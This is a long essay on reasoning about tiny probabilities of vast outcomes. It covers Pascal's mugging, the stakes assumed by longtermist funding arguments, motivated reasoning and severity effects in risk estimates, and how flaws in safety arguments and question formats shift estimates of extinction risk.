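The charge of mugging is harder to answer when the case relies on such a future. In Balfour's dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will end humanity. The stranger says that the brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and that its laboratory will lose its electricity unless somebody spends another £2 on a pint. Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion, and the brewery story a probability of one in a million if the plague is real.

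His chance of saving humanity is therefore one in a quadrillion, and with Bostrom's 10^16 future lives at stake, the pint would save ten lives in expectation. Pascal points out that humanity will probably go extinct later anyway, and puts the chance at 99 per cent. The pint would still save a tenth of a life in expectation, so he buys the pint.

The mugger then warns Pascal that he will face the same problem for the rest of his life, because every action could affect the risk of extinction. On the way to one grocery shop, Pascal might crash into a diplomat about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with an equally silly story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might put a future leader in a reckless mood, and hopes that the two dangers cancel out. As with Yudkowsky's mugger, a tiny difference in probability would stop them from cancelling out, because here a difference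 of 10^-16 is worth one expected life.

The weak point is that Pascal makes up the odds on the spot, with no more reason to say 10^-15 than 10^-25. Comparing research with ordinary charity raises another difficulty. A donor who counts the effects of research on the far future must also count those of a malaria charity, since a child it saves might grow up to prevent a catastrophe or cause one.

*Tiny probabilities of vast utilities* (Kokotajlo, 2018) compares a mugger much like Yudkowsky's with a fundraiser who also asks for $5, to prevent human extinction. The fundraiser admits that the donation will almost certainly make no difference. But she argues that 10^40 future lives are at stake and the chance of success is surely better than 1 in 10^40, so the donation saves at least one life in expectation. Neither the mugger nor the fundraiser gives any evidence that the money would help.

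Kokotajlo thinks most real projects don't need the fundraiser's argument, because their supporters believe the odds are similar to those of everyday precautions. By his figures, wearing a seatbelt for a 100-mile drive has about a one in a million chance of saving your life. A rule against AI safety research at those odds would also rule out wearing seatbelts. He accepts that this defense of the research fails if its supporters are wrong about the odds by many orders of magnitude.

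Some people argue like the fundraiser. Thorstad's *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* (2025) quotes the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who gives an estimate of 10^52 future people a 0.01 per cent chance of being right. That leaves 10^48 people in expectation, so reducing existential risk by 10^-20 would create 10^28 lives in expectation. Among people alive today, the same reduction would save less than a billionth of a life in expectation.

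Thorstad objects that the blogger assigns a modest-sounding probability to an extraordinary claim without giving much evidence, which anyone can do. His example is a future in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols. It would be terrible, but he wouldn't hesitate to give it a probability below 10^-100. Most strong claims about the far future must be very unlikely, because so many of them contradict each other.

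The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, whom Thorstad also criticises, replied that people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting point as the default. That seems fair, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. A high risk of extinction this century doesn't make a vast future any more likely either. In a separate paper on how hard it is to predict effects on the far future, Tarsney (2023) reaches mixed conclusions. The case for longtermism looks robust in his models if we maximise expected value and are willing to rely on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs.

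### When nobody can measure the effect

The comparison with voting is strongest where we can estimate the odds. The chance that one vote decides an election is roughly 1/N to 10/N, where N is the number of voters, depending on how close the race is. With 100 million voters, that is between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million. If a voter thinks the better candidate would benefit each of 100 million people by $1,000, the expected benefit of her vote is between $1,000 and $10,000. Polls and past results help us estimate the odds, and the mechanism is simple because officials count each ballot once.

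We have no record of how often work similar to extinction research has succeeded. We also don't know how much research would be enough, and one paper might matter more than a thousand others. Wiblin's guess for a career spans a factor of 1,000, and he doesn't give a model for it. Kokotajlo recommends making a rough model anyway, because intuition is even worse at telling such small numbers apart. Making a model can help researchers find a bad assumption, though it can't make up for the missing record.

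Research can also backfire, whereas a vote for one candidate never adds to her opponent's total. A laboratory that studies dangerous viruses can leak one, and safety researchers disagree about which of their own projects make AI more dangerous. If a grant has a 1 in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 0.9 in a million chance of causing one, it reduces the chance of catastrophe by 1 in 10 million. A small error in either estimate could mean that the grant increases the risk instead. Wiblin's argument about groups doesn't justify the work in that case, because more people doing it would cause more harm.

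Voting is a good counterexample to the claim that acting on long odds is always irrational, but we can't use it to estimate the odds for research. The size of a probability is also separate from its reliability. Astronomers can count asteroids, so an estimate of a one in a billion chance that a new telescope prevents an impact might be better supported than an estimate of a one in a thousand chance that an AI safety project works.

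Price points out that risk managers often have to rely on experts' rough judgements. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA had no large trials to draw on. Its managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Even if the engineers had overestimated the risk tenfold, it would still have been a hundred times higher than the managers' target.

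The physicist Kent (2026) suggests in *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* that before such a product of probability and impact sways us, we should have at least a lower bound on the probability, an upper bound on the impact, and a survey of other hypotheses whose products are similar or larger.

He had argued about such products before, when discussing the hypothesis that a particle collider might create "killer strangelets" and destroy the Earth. He pointed out that a probability of at most 2 × 10^-5, which may sound reassuring, allows for about 100,000 expected deaths among people now alive. If future people count as well, the figure is very roughly 10^13.

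The upper bound on impact stops a mugger from raising his offer indefinitely, and the survey should turn up cases like Balfour's shops, where a rival story supports the opposite action. But multiplying a lower bound on the probability by an upper bound on the impact doesn't give a minimum for the expected impact, so a donor also needs a lower bound on the impact. For extinction, this can be the number of people now alive.

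Kent applies these ideas to his own field. He gives 1 per cent credence to the hypothesis that physics allows measurements beyond quantum theory and that these will make computers much more powerful in the medium term. He would prefer humans to make such a discovery while they can still steer AI. He thinks credences a thousand times smaller would still justify the research, unless Pascal's mugging is a reason for a very large discount.

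Kent's example doesn't yet meet his own conditions. He describes the impact as a "Technological and AI revolution" without putting an upper bound on it. His credences are also for the physics being true, not for the chance that funding the research would improve the future. When he compares his hypotheses with known threats, he cites Ord as giving 1 in 100 for nuclear war and climate change, but Ord's table gives 1 in 1,000 for each. He admits he has no definitive answers and calls for a larger effort to find them.

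### How many people does the argument need?

To see how much an argument relies on the far future, a donor can work out the smallest stake at which it would succeed. Let C be the cost of the project, q the contributor's chance of preventing extinction minus the chance of causing it, and b the cost of saving a life in the best alternative way. The project matches the alternative when the number of lives at stake is

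$$S_{\text{min}} = \frac{C}{q \times b}$$

If the answer is below 8 billion, the argument holds even when counting only people now alive. If it is higher, the argument holds only if future people are included and count as much as present ones. The table assumes that the alternative saves a life for $5,000. Since Gowers doesn't give a cost, it also assumes that his 0.1-point cut would cost $1 billion.

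| Project | Cost | Chance of making the difference | Lives that must be at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians' work on AI safety | $1 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 200 million |
| Targeted spending on AI, at the suggested lower bound | $1 billion | 1 in 100,000 | 20 billion |
| The pint of beer | £2 | 1 in 10^15 | About 500 billion |
| The fundraiser's donation | $5 | 1 in 10^40 | 10^37 |

The targeted spending needs 12 billion future people, which is not an astronomical number: about a century of births at the current rate. The fundraiser needs a future far larger than Bostrom's 10^16 lives on Earth. The pint needs only about 60 times the present population because Pascal assigned it a generous probability. At a probability of 10^-25, it would need about 5 × 10^21 people.

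The donor should therefore repeat the calculation with the lowest probability that she can't rule out. Counting only people now alive, the mathematicians' work would still break even if its chance of success were 40 times lower, at 1 in 40,000. At one in a million, the calculation would have to include 200 billion people for the work to break even.

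## How stakes and motives affect judgements of probability

The lowest probability that a donor can't rule out is someone's judgement, which could be distorted in two ways. The person making it may want a particular answer and reason towards it. Or the danger may seem more likely to her because it would be so terrible, even if she would rather it weren't real. The second distortion is a severity effect, a change in how probable someone judges an event to be, caused by how bad the event would be.

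### How people reason towards a conclusion

The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out an influential account of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). In her view, people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and they accept the conclusion only if they succeed. This means they can't believe whatever they like, but their wish influences their reasoning as they build the case.

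Wanting something to be true affects what a person remembers. In Kunda's example, people who want to believe that they will succeed academically may recall more of their past successes than their failures. They may also construct a new theory from what they know, such as that their personality suits academic work. Similarly, a biologist who wants her work on pandemics to matter might readily recall the laboratory accidents that nearly caused an outbreak, and not think of the decades of work that caused none.

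Motives can also lead people to apply uneven standards of proof. Suppose the biologist has five papers that put the risk low and five that put it high, and two in each group contain a serious flaw. If she looks for flaws only in the papers that put the risk low, she will reject two of them and keep all five high estimates, and she could defend both rejections to a colleague.

Kunda calls the result an "illusion of objectivity". The biologist doesn't realise that she has drawn on only part of what she knows, or that she might have justified the opposite conclusion if she had wanted to. Expertise doesn't reliably prevent this. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, the legal scholar Dan Kahan says that some researchers have found expert scientists judging evidence partly by whether it supports the exciting conclusion they want.

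People's need to justify their beliefs limits how far their wishes can move those beliefs, but the limit is tighter in some subjects than in others. If a weather forecaster keeps giving a 10 per cent chance of rain and it rains every other day, the forecasts will soon be hard to justify. Nobody gets that kind of feedback about extinction. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent per century gives humanity a 90 per cent chance of surviving the century, and someone who puts it at 1 per cent gives a 99 per cent chance, so a century of survival would be only weak evidence for the lower estimate.

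Ambiguous evidence also loosens the limit on motivated reasoning, because more than one conclusion can seem reasonable. Someone estimating the risk from advanced AI could compare it with earlier technologies, none of which has wiped out humanity, or with the arrival of a more capable species, which has often gone badly for the less capable one. A dispassionate observer might accept either comparison. The 2,000 centuries of human survival that Ord cites leave much less room for choice when estimating natural risks.

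In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*, Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2022) ran four experiments in which 1,116 participants had to recognise visual patterns, some of which could bring an electric shock or a loss of money. Participants were less likely to identify a pattern correctly if it threatened them, and this bias grew as the images became more ambiguous.

Wanting to be accurate can improve people's judgements. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on stereotypes and first impressions. But in experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, this worked only if people knew before they saw the evidence that they would have to justify themselves. People also need a better method to switch to, and have to recognise that it is better. Without one, extra effort can make their judgements worse. In another experiment, people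 who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant information. Experts on extinction don't agree on which method is best, so wanting to get the answer right may help them less than it helps people in subjects with settled methods.

### Whether worse outcomes seem more likely

A severity effect is hard to test for with real events, because disasters tend to be rarer than nuisances, and people overestimate the frequency of rare events whether or not they are disastrous. In 1981, for example, the psychologist Thomas Wallsten found that radiographers had overestimated the chance that a lesion was a malignant tumour. But malignant tumours are relatively rare, so rarity alone may explain the overestimate.

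Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided the problem by showing everyone the same probability. Online participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count quickly, representing the trees in an orchard. They estimated the chance that a farmer's young daughter, picking an apple at random, would pick it from a bad tree. Some read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, others that they were merely sour. Each person judged three grids, with bad trees making up less than 5 per cent, half, or more than 90 per cent of the orchard.

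People gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous. The researchers found a smaller effect when they repeated the experiment, and again when they used new colours and proportions.

Harris also ran two experiments, not among the five in the article, about a bomber that was short of fuel and had to drop its bomb. The bomb could fall on a river or on the land, which was a crowded city in one version and empty fields in the other. Severity made no difference to the estimates of the 61 people in the first experiment or the 110 in the second. This may be because nobody in the story could do anything about the bomb, whereas the farmer might still keep his daughter out of the orchard.

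To test this, Harris and colleagues told all participants that the apples were poisonous and varied what the farmer could do. In one version, he had already tried every feasible step. In the other, he wanted the participant's estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence. Estimates were higher in the second version. This counts against the idea that fear alone inflates estimates, because people usually feel more afraid when they have less control.

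The last experiment varied both severity and control in a story about debris falling from training flights, over either a town or a wasteland. Severity raised the estimates when the air force was asking for advice on where to train, but not when it had no other airspace. Planned comparisons showed this predicted pattern, but the overall test for an interaction between severity and control was not significant.

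| Comparison | People analysed | Partial eta squared | Approximate gap in estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous or sour apples | 73 | 0.09 | 5 percentage points |
| The same, repeated | 100 | 0.04 | 2.5 points |
| The same, with new grids | 227 | 0.02 | 3 points |
| Poisonous apples, with or without control | 192 | 0.03 | 3 points |
| Debris over a town or a wasteland | 205 | 0.02 | 2.5 points |

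Partial eta squared is the share of the variation in estimates associated with the factor tested, after excluding variation due to the other factors. The gaps are rough calculations from the test statistics. The first effect is moderate and comes from the smallest sample, and the rest are small.

Vosgerau (2010), in *How prevalent is wishful thinking?*, proposed a different explanation, which is that having a stake in an event makes people aroused, and they mistake the arousal for a sign that the event is likely. This stake-likelihood effect should make both wonderful and terrible outcomes seem more probable. Vosgerau reported support for it from four studies, including one of soccer fans. If he is right, estimates of extinction risk could be too high even when nobody can act on them, because the stake is so large.

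In *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis* (2016), de Molière and Harris reported that they couldn't reproduce Vosgerau's results, either by repeating his methods or by testing the same idea in other ways. Their meta-analysis supported the hypothesis of no effect. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists no other attempt to replicate Vosgerau's studies. The evidence for the stake-likelihood effect is weak for now, but Harris had already published a rival to Vosgerau's explanation, so a replication by researchers committed to neither explanation would be useful.

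### When an underestimate costs more

Harris and colleagues prefer an explanation similar to one that Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, gave for several other findings. Erring in one direction is often worse than erring in the other. If a doctor mentions a "slight chance" of skin cancer, a patient who takes the phrase too lightly may skip her check-ups and die. If she takes it too seriously, the result is little more than some unnecessary monitoring, so she leans towards the higher interpretation. In an earlier experiment, Weber and Denis Hilton asked people what number they took such phrases to mean. Those who thought they were equally likely to get skin cancer and stomach trouble gave "slight chance" a higher number when it referred to cancer.

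Weber illustrates the idea with a used car. A mechanic values it at $2,300 and an uncle who likes fixing cars values it at $1,800. Someone who gives the mechanic's opinion a weight of 0.7 and the uncle's 0.3 would estimate $2,150. But a buyer is afraid of paying too much and moves some weight to the lower figure, while a seller does the opposite. If each shifts the estimate by a quarter of the $500 gap, then although they have seen the same evidence, the buyer thinks the car is worth $2,025 and the seller thinks it is worth $2,275.

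Weber's theory predicts no effect when overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, and a reversed effect when overestimating is worse. It therefore applies to complacency as well as alarm. A government adviser who will be blamed for a missed pandemic has a reason to give a high estimate, while a company's safety officer who will be blamed for a needless recall has a reason to give a low one.

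It is less clear whether people in this position believe the number they give. Weber suggests that they start from a best guess and imagine alternatives to it, with more of them on the side where a mistake would be serious. That would change what they believe. Or they might keep the same belief and state a safer number. Harris and colleagues recorded only the numbers people gave, which fit either explanation.

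### Counting the stake twice

People can have good reason to take precautions against a disaster they think is unlikely. Suppose that leaving the house when the smoke alarm rings costs a family $10 in inconvenience, and that staying inside during a fire would cost them $10 million. They should leave whenever the chance of a fire is above one in a million. A good alarm will therefore ring many times for every real fire, and the family can rationally leave every time while believing there is almost certainly no fire.

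Now suppose the chance of a fire is 1 in 1,000, so staying inside has an expected cost of $10,000. The father says, "Let's call it 1 in 10, to be safe", and gets an expected cost of $1 million. This makes no difference if they can walk out of the front door. But if the door is stuck and they can only get out by jumping from a window, which would cause injuries costing $50,000, his calculation favours jumping even though staying has the lower expected cost. He has counted the severity of a fire twice, once when he raised the probability and again when he multiplied it by the loss.

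An expert adviser can cause the same error even if she reasons carefully. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 in 11 chance that the risk of extinction from some pathogen is 1 in 10,000, and a 1 in 11 chance that it is 1 in 100. Her overall probability of extinction is

$$\frac{10}{11} \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{11} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{1{,}000}$$

She has to report a single figure, and believes that an underestimate does 20 times as much harm as an overestimate of the same size. If her figure is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100, raising it slightly has a 10 in 11 chance of doing one unit of harm and a 1 in 11 chance of preventing 20 units. Raising it therefore reduces the expected harm, so she keeps raising it until she reaches 1 in 100.

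That could be sensible if a health minister will compare the figure with a fixed threshold for action, but it causes errors if a funder uses the figure to calculate expected value. Take the earlier example of a $10 million laboratory that would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk, and count only people now alive.

| Probability the funder uses | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
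| 1 in 1,000 (overall probability) | 800 | $12,500 |
| 1 in 100 (precautionary figure) | 8,000 | $1,250 |

If the funder could save lives elsewhere for $5,000 each, the precautionary figure would wrongly make the laboratory look like the better choice. The adviser could avoid this by reporting 1 in 1,000 and saying separately how much extra caution she recommends. A funder who thinks extinction is bad beyond the deaths it causes can then give it extra weight without counting that weight twice.

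The same thing can happen in reverse. An adviser to a company that makes a risky product might think overestimates are at least as harmful as underestimates, because they delay the product. With the same beliefs about the risk, she would report 1 in 10,000. A manager who then weighs her figure against the harm of delay would count that harm twice, and would put the expected deaths at 800,000 instead of 8 million.

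Severity can distort a decision without affecting the estimate of the probability. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) argue in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* that frightened people often neglect the probability and exaggerate the benefits of precautions. For a research project, this would inflate the estimate of f, the share of the risk that the project removes, without changing the estimate of p.

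Other people can also mistake a precaution for a belief that the danger is likely. Seybert (2009) notes in *Contagion of Wishful Thinking in Markets* that people bet more heavily on outcomes they want, although there is only weak evidence that they think those outcomes more likely. In two laboratory experiments, other traders took such bets as a sign of better information and changed their own beliefs. These bets were on desirable outcomes, but onlookers could misread a donation to prevent a bad outcome in a similar way. Someone who gives a million dollars to prevent a catastrophe may think it has a 1 in 1,000 chance, while people who hear about the gift assume she thinks it much more likely.

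### Motives in both directions

A researcher who has spent ten years on a threat has a motive to think it serious. If it isn't, she has given up other careers for nothing, and her public warnings may look foolish. Funding and recruitment can strengthen the motive. But she also has motives for a low estimate. She presumably wants her children to live long lives, and colleagues in other fields may treat her as a crank if her estimate is too high.

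Developers of a dangerous technology have the opposite motive, because their work is easier to defend if the risk is small. NASA's managers may be an example. Their target for the shuttle's risk was a thousand times lower than their engineers' estimate. The gap fits their motives, but that doesn't show that the motives caused it. Developers can also benefit from a high estimate. A system that could end the world sounds powerful, and someone who thinks it is coming anyway can argue that a careful company should build it first.

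Nearly everyone has a motive not to believe in doom, but experiments on wishful thinking have had mixed results. The psychologists Maya Bar-Hillel and David Budescu found that people rated good outcomes as more probable than neutral ones in only 30 per cent of about 1,300 judgements. Engelmann and colleagues point out that laboratory studies have mostly used good outcomes, while field studies usually involve bad ones, so laboratory studies may not have covered the situations where people most want to deceive themselves. Their results with shocks support this. But fear can also make people more realistic. In a laboratory experiment, and among firefighters on duty, people who felt threatened became better at taking in bad news.

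The wording of the question may matter too. Psychologists gave people a favourite in a basketball game or an endurance race, and found that the preference affected people's predictions of who would win more than their judgements of how likely each contestant was to win. Somebody who says "we'll be fine" might therefore give a less optimistic answer when asked for a probability.

A match between what people want and what they expect doesn't prove that the desire caused the expectation, as Krizan and Windschitl (2009) point out about optimism in general. People may go into safety research because they already think AI is dangerous, or join a company that builds it because they already think it is safe. Kunda describes a similar criticism from the 1970s, when psychologists argued that people might reach apparently self-serving conclusions simply because their existing beliefs made those conclusions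 seem more plausible. To show that a motive matters, an experimenter has to vary it while keeping the evidence the same, and researchers can't randomly assign people to careers in existential risk.

### From apples to extinction

None of these experiments measured experts' estimates of the risk of human extinction. Harris and colleagues' participants spent about three minutes on a story about apples or aircraft while looking at a picture that showed the right answer. An expert on AI has no such picture and gets no feedback, so motives and severity should have more room to affect her judgement. But she also has years of knowledge and critics who will attack her reasoning, which should limit that effect. The experiments don't show which matters more, so they are a reason to check expert estimates for distortion but not to conclude that any particular estimate is distorted.

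They also provide no correction for such an estimate. A gap of three percentage points is trivial if the true probability is 50 per cent. If severity added the same three points to a risk of 0.1 per cent, the estimate would be 3.1 per cent, which is 31 times too high. If severity instead raised every estimate by the same proportion, a rise from 50 to 53 per cent would be an increase of 6 per cent, and the estimate for the smaller risk would be only 0.106 per cent.

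In the three experiments comparing poisonous with sour apples, the gap in estimates didn't clearly depend on how many of the trees were bad, which looks more like a fixed addition than a fixed proportion. But even the orchard with the fewest bad trees is a poor guide to a risk of 1 in 1,000, because the answer scale went up in steps of five percentage points. A participant who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000, or 1 in a million, could choose only 0 or 5 per cent.

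## How small a probability estimate may be

Scientists who calculate a risk can report far smaller numbers than a survey's answer scale allows. A safety report might put the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that readers shouldn't simply adopt such a figure, because it is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, and the argument may contain an unnoticed mistake.

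Let r be the risk that the report gives, m the chance that its argument is mistaken, and d the chance of the catastrophe if it is. The overall probability of the catastrophe is then

$$(1 - m)\,r + m\,d$$

The report's estimate, r, is the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound, but the reader needs the overall probability, which also covers the case where the argument is flawed. Suppose r is 10^-9, and the reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the argument is flawed. If it is flawed, she thinks the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. This possibility adds 10^-3 × 10^-3 = 10^-6 to her overall estimate, which should therefore be about a thousand times higher than the report's.

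The same doubt about the argument makes almost no difference to a reported risk of 10 per cent, and it lowers a reported risk close to 100 per cent. The formula moves an estimate towards the probability the reader would assign if the argument failed. For a reported risk of one in a billion, that probability is nearly always higher.

The chance of a serious flaw in the report may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. They divide the possible flaws into errors of calculation, model and theory. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another was written for metric ones. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 understood the physics, but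 their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he put the Earth's age at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet.

### The collider case

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on particle colliders. Some people feared that colliders might create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that could convert the Earth into more of itself. In 1999, physicists calculated that the chance of this at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider was below 2 × 10^-9 for each year of operation. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the upper bound they had calculated.

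Physicists had reassured the public that cosmic rays cause similar collisions all the time, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars are still here. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in this argument, a selection effect. If such collisions usually destroyed planets, the only people around to consider the question would live on a planet that had been lucky. Even after correcting for this effect, they put the risk from accelerators below 10^-12 a year.

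The Large Hadron Collider, near Geneva, raised a different fear, that it might produce a black hole. Its defenders gave three arguments, each needed only if the previous ones failed. Any black hole should evaporate at once. If it didn't, it would be dangerous only if it could quickly shed its electric charge, which was unlikely. If it could, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

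Ord and colleagues praised this structure, because several arguments are much less likely to all fail than any one of them is. Three independent arguments that each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing would all fail only once in a million cases. But they still didn't think the safety report should settle the question. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment would require the probability of destroying the Earth to be below about 1.5 × 10^-7. Even if the case for safety had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent to meet that limit. They thought it would be overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

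The collider has since run for years without causing a catastrophe, but this is weak evidence about who was right, because the same would probably have happened even if the risk had been a thousand times the acceptable limit.

### Why the formula sets no minimum

Nobody measured the 0.15 per cent, and it isn't clear that a sceptic has to argue for a lower figure, because many flaws in a safety argument leave the danger roughly where it was. A rounding error might make the calculated risk wrong by a factor of two, but it gives no reason to think that a collider can destroy a planet. That would require the physics to be wrong in a particular way. If the chance of a flaw is one in 10,000 and the chance of disaster given a flaw is one in a million, the second term in the formula is 10^-10.

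The possibility of error doesn't always raise a small probability. Suppose someone holds one of 10 million lottery tickets and calculates that it has a 1 in 10 million chance of winning. There may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that she is wrong about how the draw works, perhaps because the machine favours some numbers. But she has no reason to think it favours hers, so her chance of winning is still 1 in 10 million whether or not she is wrong. Ord and colleagues accept that people can estimate probabilities this small, and note that nobody could run a lottery otherwise.

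They also consider the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to end the world, so the expected losses balance. As with Pascal's mugger, if the stake were large enough, this reply would work only if the two probabilities were exactly equal. A stronger reply is that both probabilities can be tiny. If they differ by 10^-30, the expected losses among 8 billion people differ by less than a billionth of a billionth of a life.

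Their own paper might be flawed too. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that readers should take the report's 10^-9 at face value, and a 10 per cent chance that the paper's method works and the right answer is 10^-6. The estimate would still rise to about 10^-7. The 10^-6 figure again depends on how likely the disaster is if the report's argument has failed.

### Percentages, odds and reference events

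People don't seem to have stable probability estimates for events this rare. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 912 college graduates about the risk of human extinction. It had asked experts and superforecasters (people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate) the same questions in a separate tournament.

The institute then asked the same group to estimate each risk by completing the phrase "1 in X". It gave them about ten reference events with known probabilities, including a fair coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The group's median probability estimates fell sharply with this format.

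| Event by 2100 | Original survey | With "1 in X" and reference events | Approximate fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000-fold |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000-fold |

For the 8 billion people now alive, the first estimate for all causes implies 400 million expected deaths, and the second implies about 530 deaths. A funder would spend enormous sums on prevention under the first estimate but might spend almost nothing under the second.

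Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the experiment with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He suggested that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2 per cent and 1 in 300,000. He gave the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who said she had to be an optimist about AI causing extinction and put the chance at perhaps 15 per cent.

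But the new answers aren't necessarily better. The institute changed the format and added the reference events at the same time, so its comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes. When it later removed the least likely reference events, several people chose the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, in which case we can learn little from the exact number they chose.

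The public's second estimate may also be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an expert estimate of one in a billion a year for a large asteroid impact, or about 1 in 13 million by 2100. If such an impact would kill everyone, the risk from asteroids alone would be slightly higher than the public's second estimate for all causes combined.

Reference events can push an estimate up as well as down. During the interview, Rodriguez guessed that an American had less than a one in a million chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000. The right answer was about 1 in 50,000. Karger cautioned that nobody knew whether reference events improve forecasts on average, but researchers can find out by asking about rare events whose frequency they know.

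At the time of the interview, the institute hadn't tried the new format on experts or superforecasters. Both groups are more used to probabilities than the public, so the format might affect them less. But even an effect a thousand times smaller than the one on the public would change their estimates several hundredfold. Until someone tests this, a person can choose the format that suits the figure they want, percentages for a frightening one or odds beside a list of freak accidents for a reassuring one, and still report the answers honestly.

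### Who has to defend the number

Thorstad and Chappell disagree about how much support a small probability needs. Thorstad uses the term "nontrivial probability gambit" for the reply that a bold claim needs only a small chance of being true, such as 1 per cent, because so much would be at stake.

Thorstad mainly argues against the time of perils hypothesis, that existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives this period. If the hypothesis is true, preventing a catastrophe now is worth far more than if it is false. In the versions that produce the largest values, the risk is 10 to 20 per cent this century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that this combination of claims deserves a probability of 1 per cent, or even 10^-15.

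Thorstad's best argument is that strong claims about the far future contradict each other. At most a hundred incompatible futures can each have a 1 per cent chance, and it is easy to name more than a hundred. He therefore thinks a strong claim should have a very low probability until extensive evidence raises it.

He adds that the gambit weakens with repetition, because each claim that enters the calculation at 1 per cent lowers the result by two orders of magnitude. If the case for a project needs eight such claims, and each has a 1 per cent chance given the ones before it, their joint probability is 10^-16. That would reduce Bostrom's 10^16 future lives to one expected life.

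Chappell's reply is about model uncertainty, the chance that the argument or model behind an estimate is wrong. Suppose a donor is 99 per cent confident in a model that puts 10^10 lives at stake, and gives the other 1 per cent to a model that puts 10^16 at stake. The expected stake is about 10^14 lives, ten thousand times what her favoured model implies. The second model contributes more to the expected stake than the first unless she puts its probability below about one in a million, and she would need a good reason to be that confident it is wrong.

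Ord and colleagues reason the same way about safety reports, though they apply the reasoning to the probability of disaster rather than the size of the stakes. An argument that the stakes are low can also be flawed, so Chappell thinks Thorstad proved too little by calling the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and the arguments for it "inconclusive". Either description could fit a hypothesis with a 10 per cent chance of being right.

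Chappell doesn't accept Thorstad's priors as the default and finds some of them extreme, such as the apparent assumption that nobody will settle other star systems within the next two thousand years. Another participant in the discussion pointed out that people want to survive and will probably keep trying to reduce the risks they face, whereas nobody is working towards the future Thorstad imagines, in which Christmas carols are compulsory. This gives some reason to expect lasting safety before anyone looks at detailed evidence.

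Chappell also complains that Thorstad misread him. Thorstad wrote that Chappell's main move was to assign a nontrivial probability without new evidence. Chappell says his numbers were illustrations, and that he was explaining what someone would have to show to rule out high stakes, not trying to persuade readers who already thought the probability negligible. Thorstad answered that academic readers don't need to be told how expected value works, and that he left out his own probability because the arguments in his paper weren't enough to support one.

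Chappell seems right about what his post argued, and right that "probably false" isn't enough. But his point is only that a 1 per cent chance would matter. The donor still has to find out whether the chance is 1 per cent or 10^-15, and an explanation of expected value can't settle that. Chappell thinks the futurist Carl Shulman has made a reasonable case that humanity could become very safe if it survives the next few centuries, and arguments of that kind can settle the question.

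### Multiplying cautious guesses

Dividing a hypothesis into parts, as Thorstad does with the time of perils, can also make its probability look too small. Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this the multiple stage fallacy. Someone lists the stages that lead to an outcome, gives each a moderate probability, and multiplies them to get a tiny one. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* notes that people could do this to almost any proposition if they tried hard enough to find stages.

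Yudkowsky's example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination in 2016. According to *the multi stage fallacy and the 10 lock problem* (van Gelder, 2016), Silver reasoned that Trump had to get through six stages and had a 50 per cent chance at each. Multiplying the six chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6 per cent.

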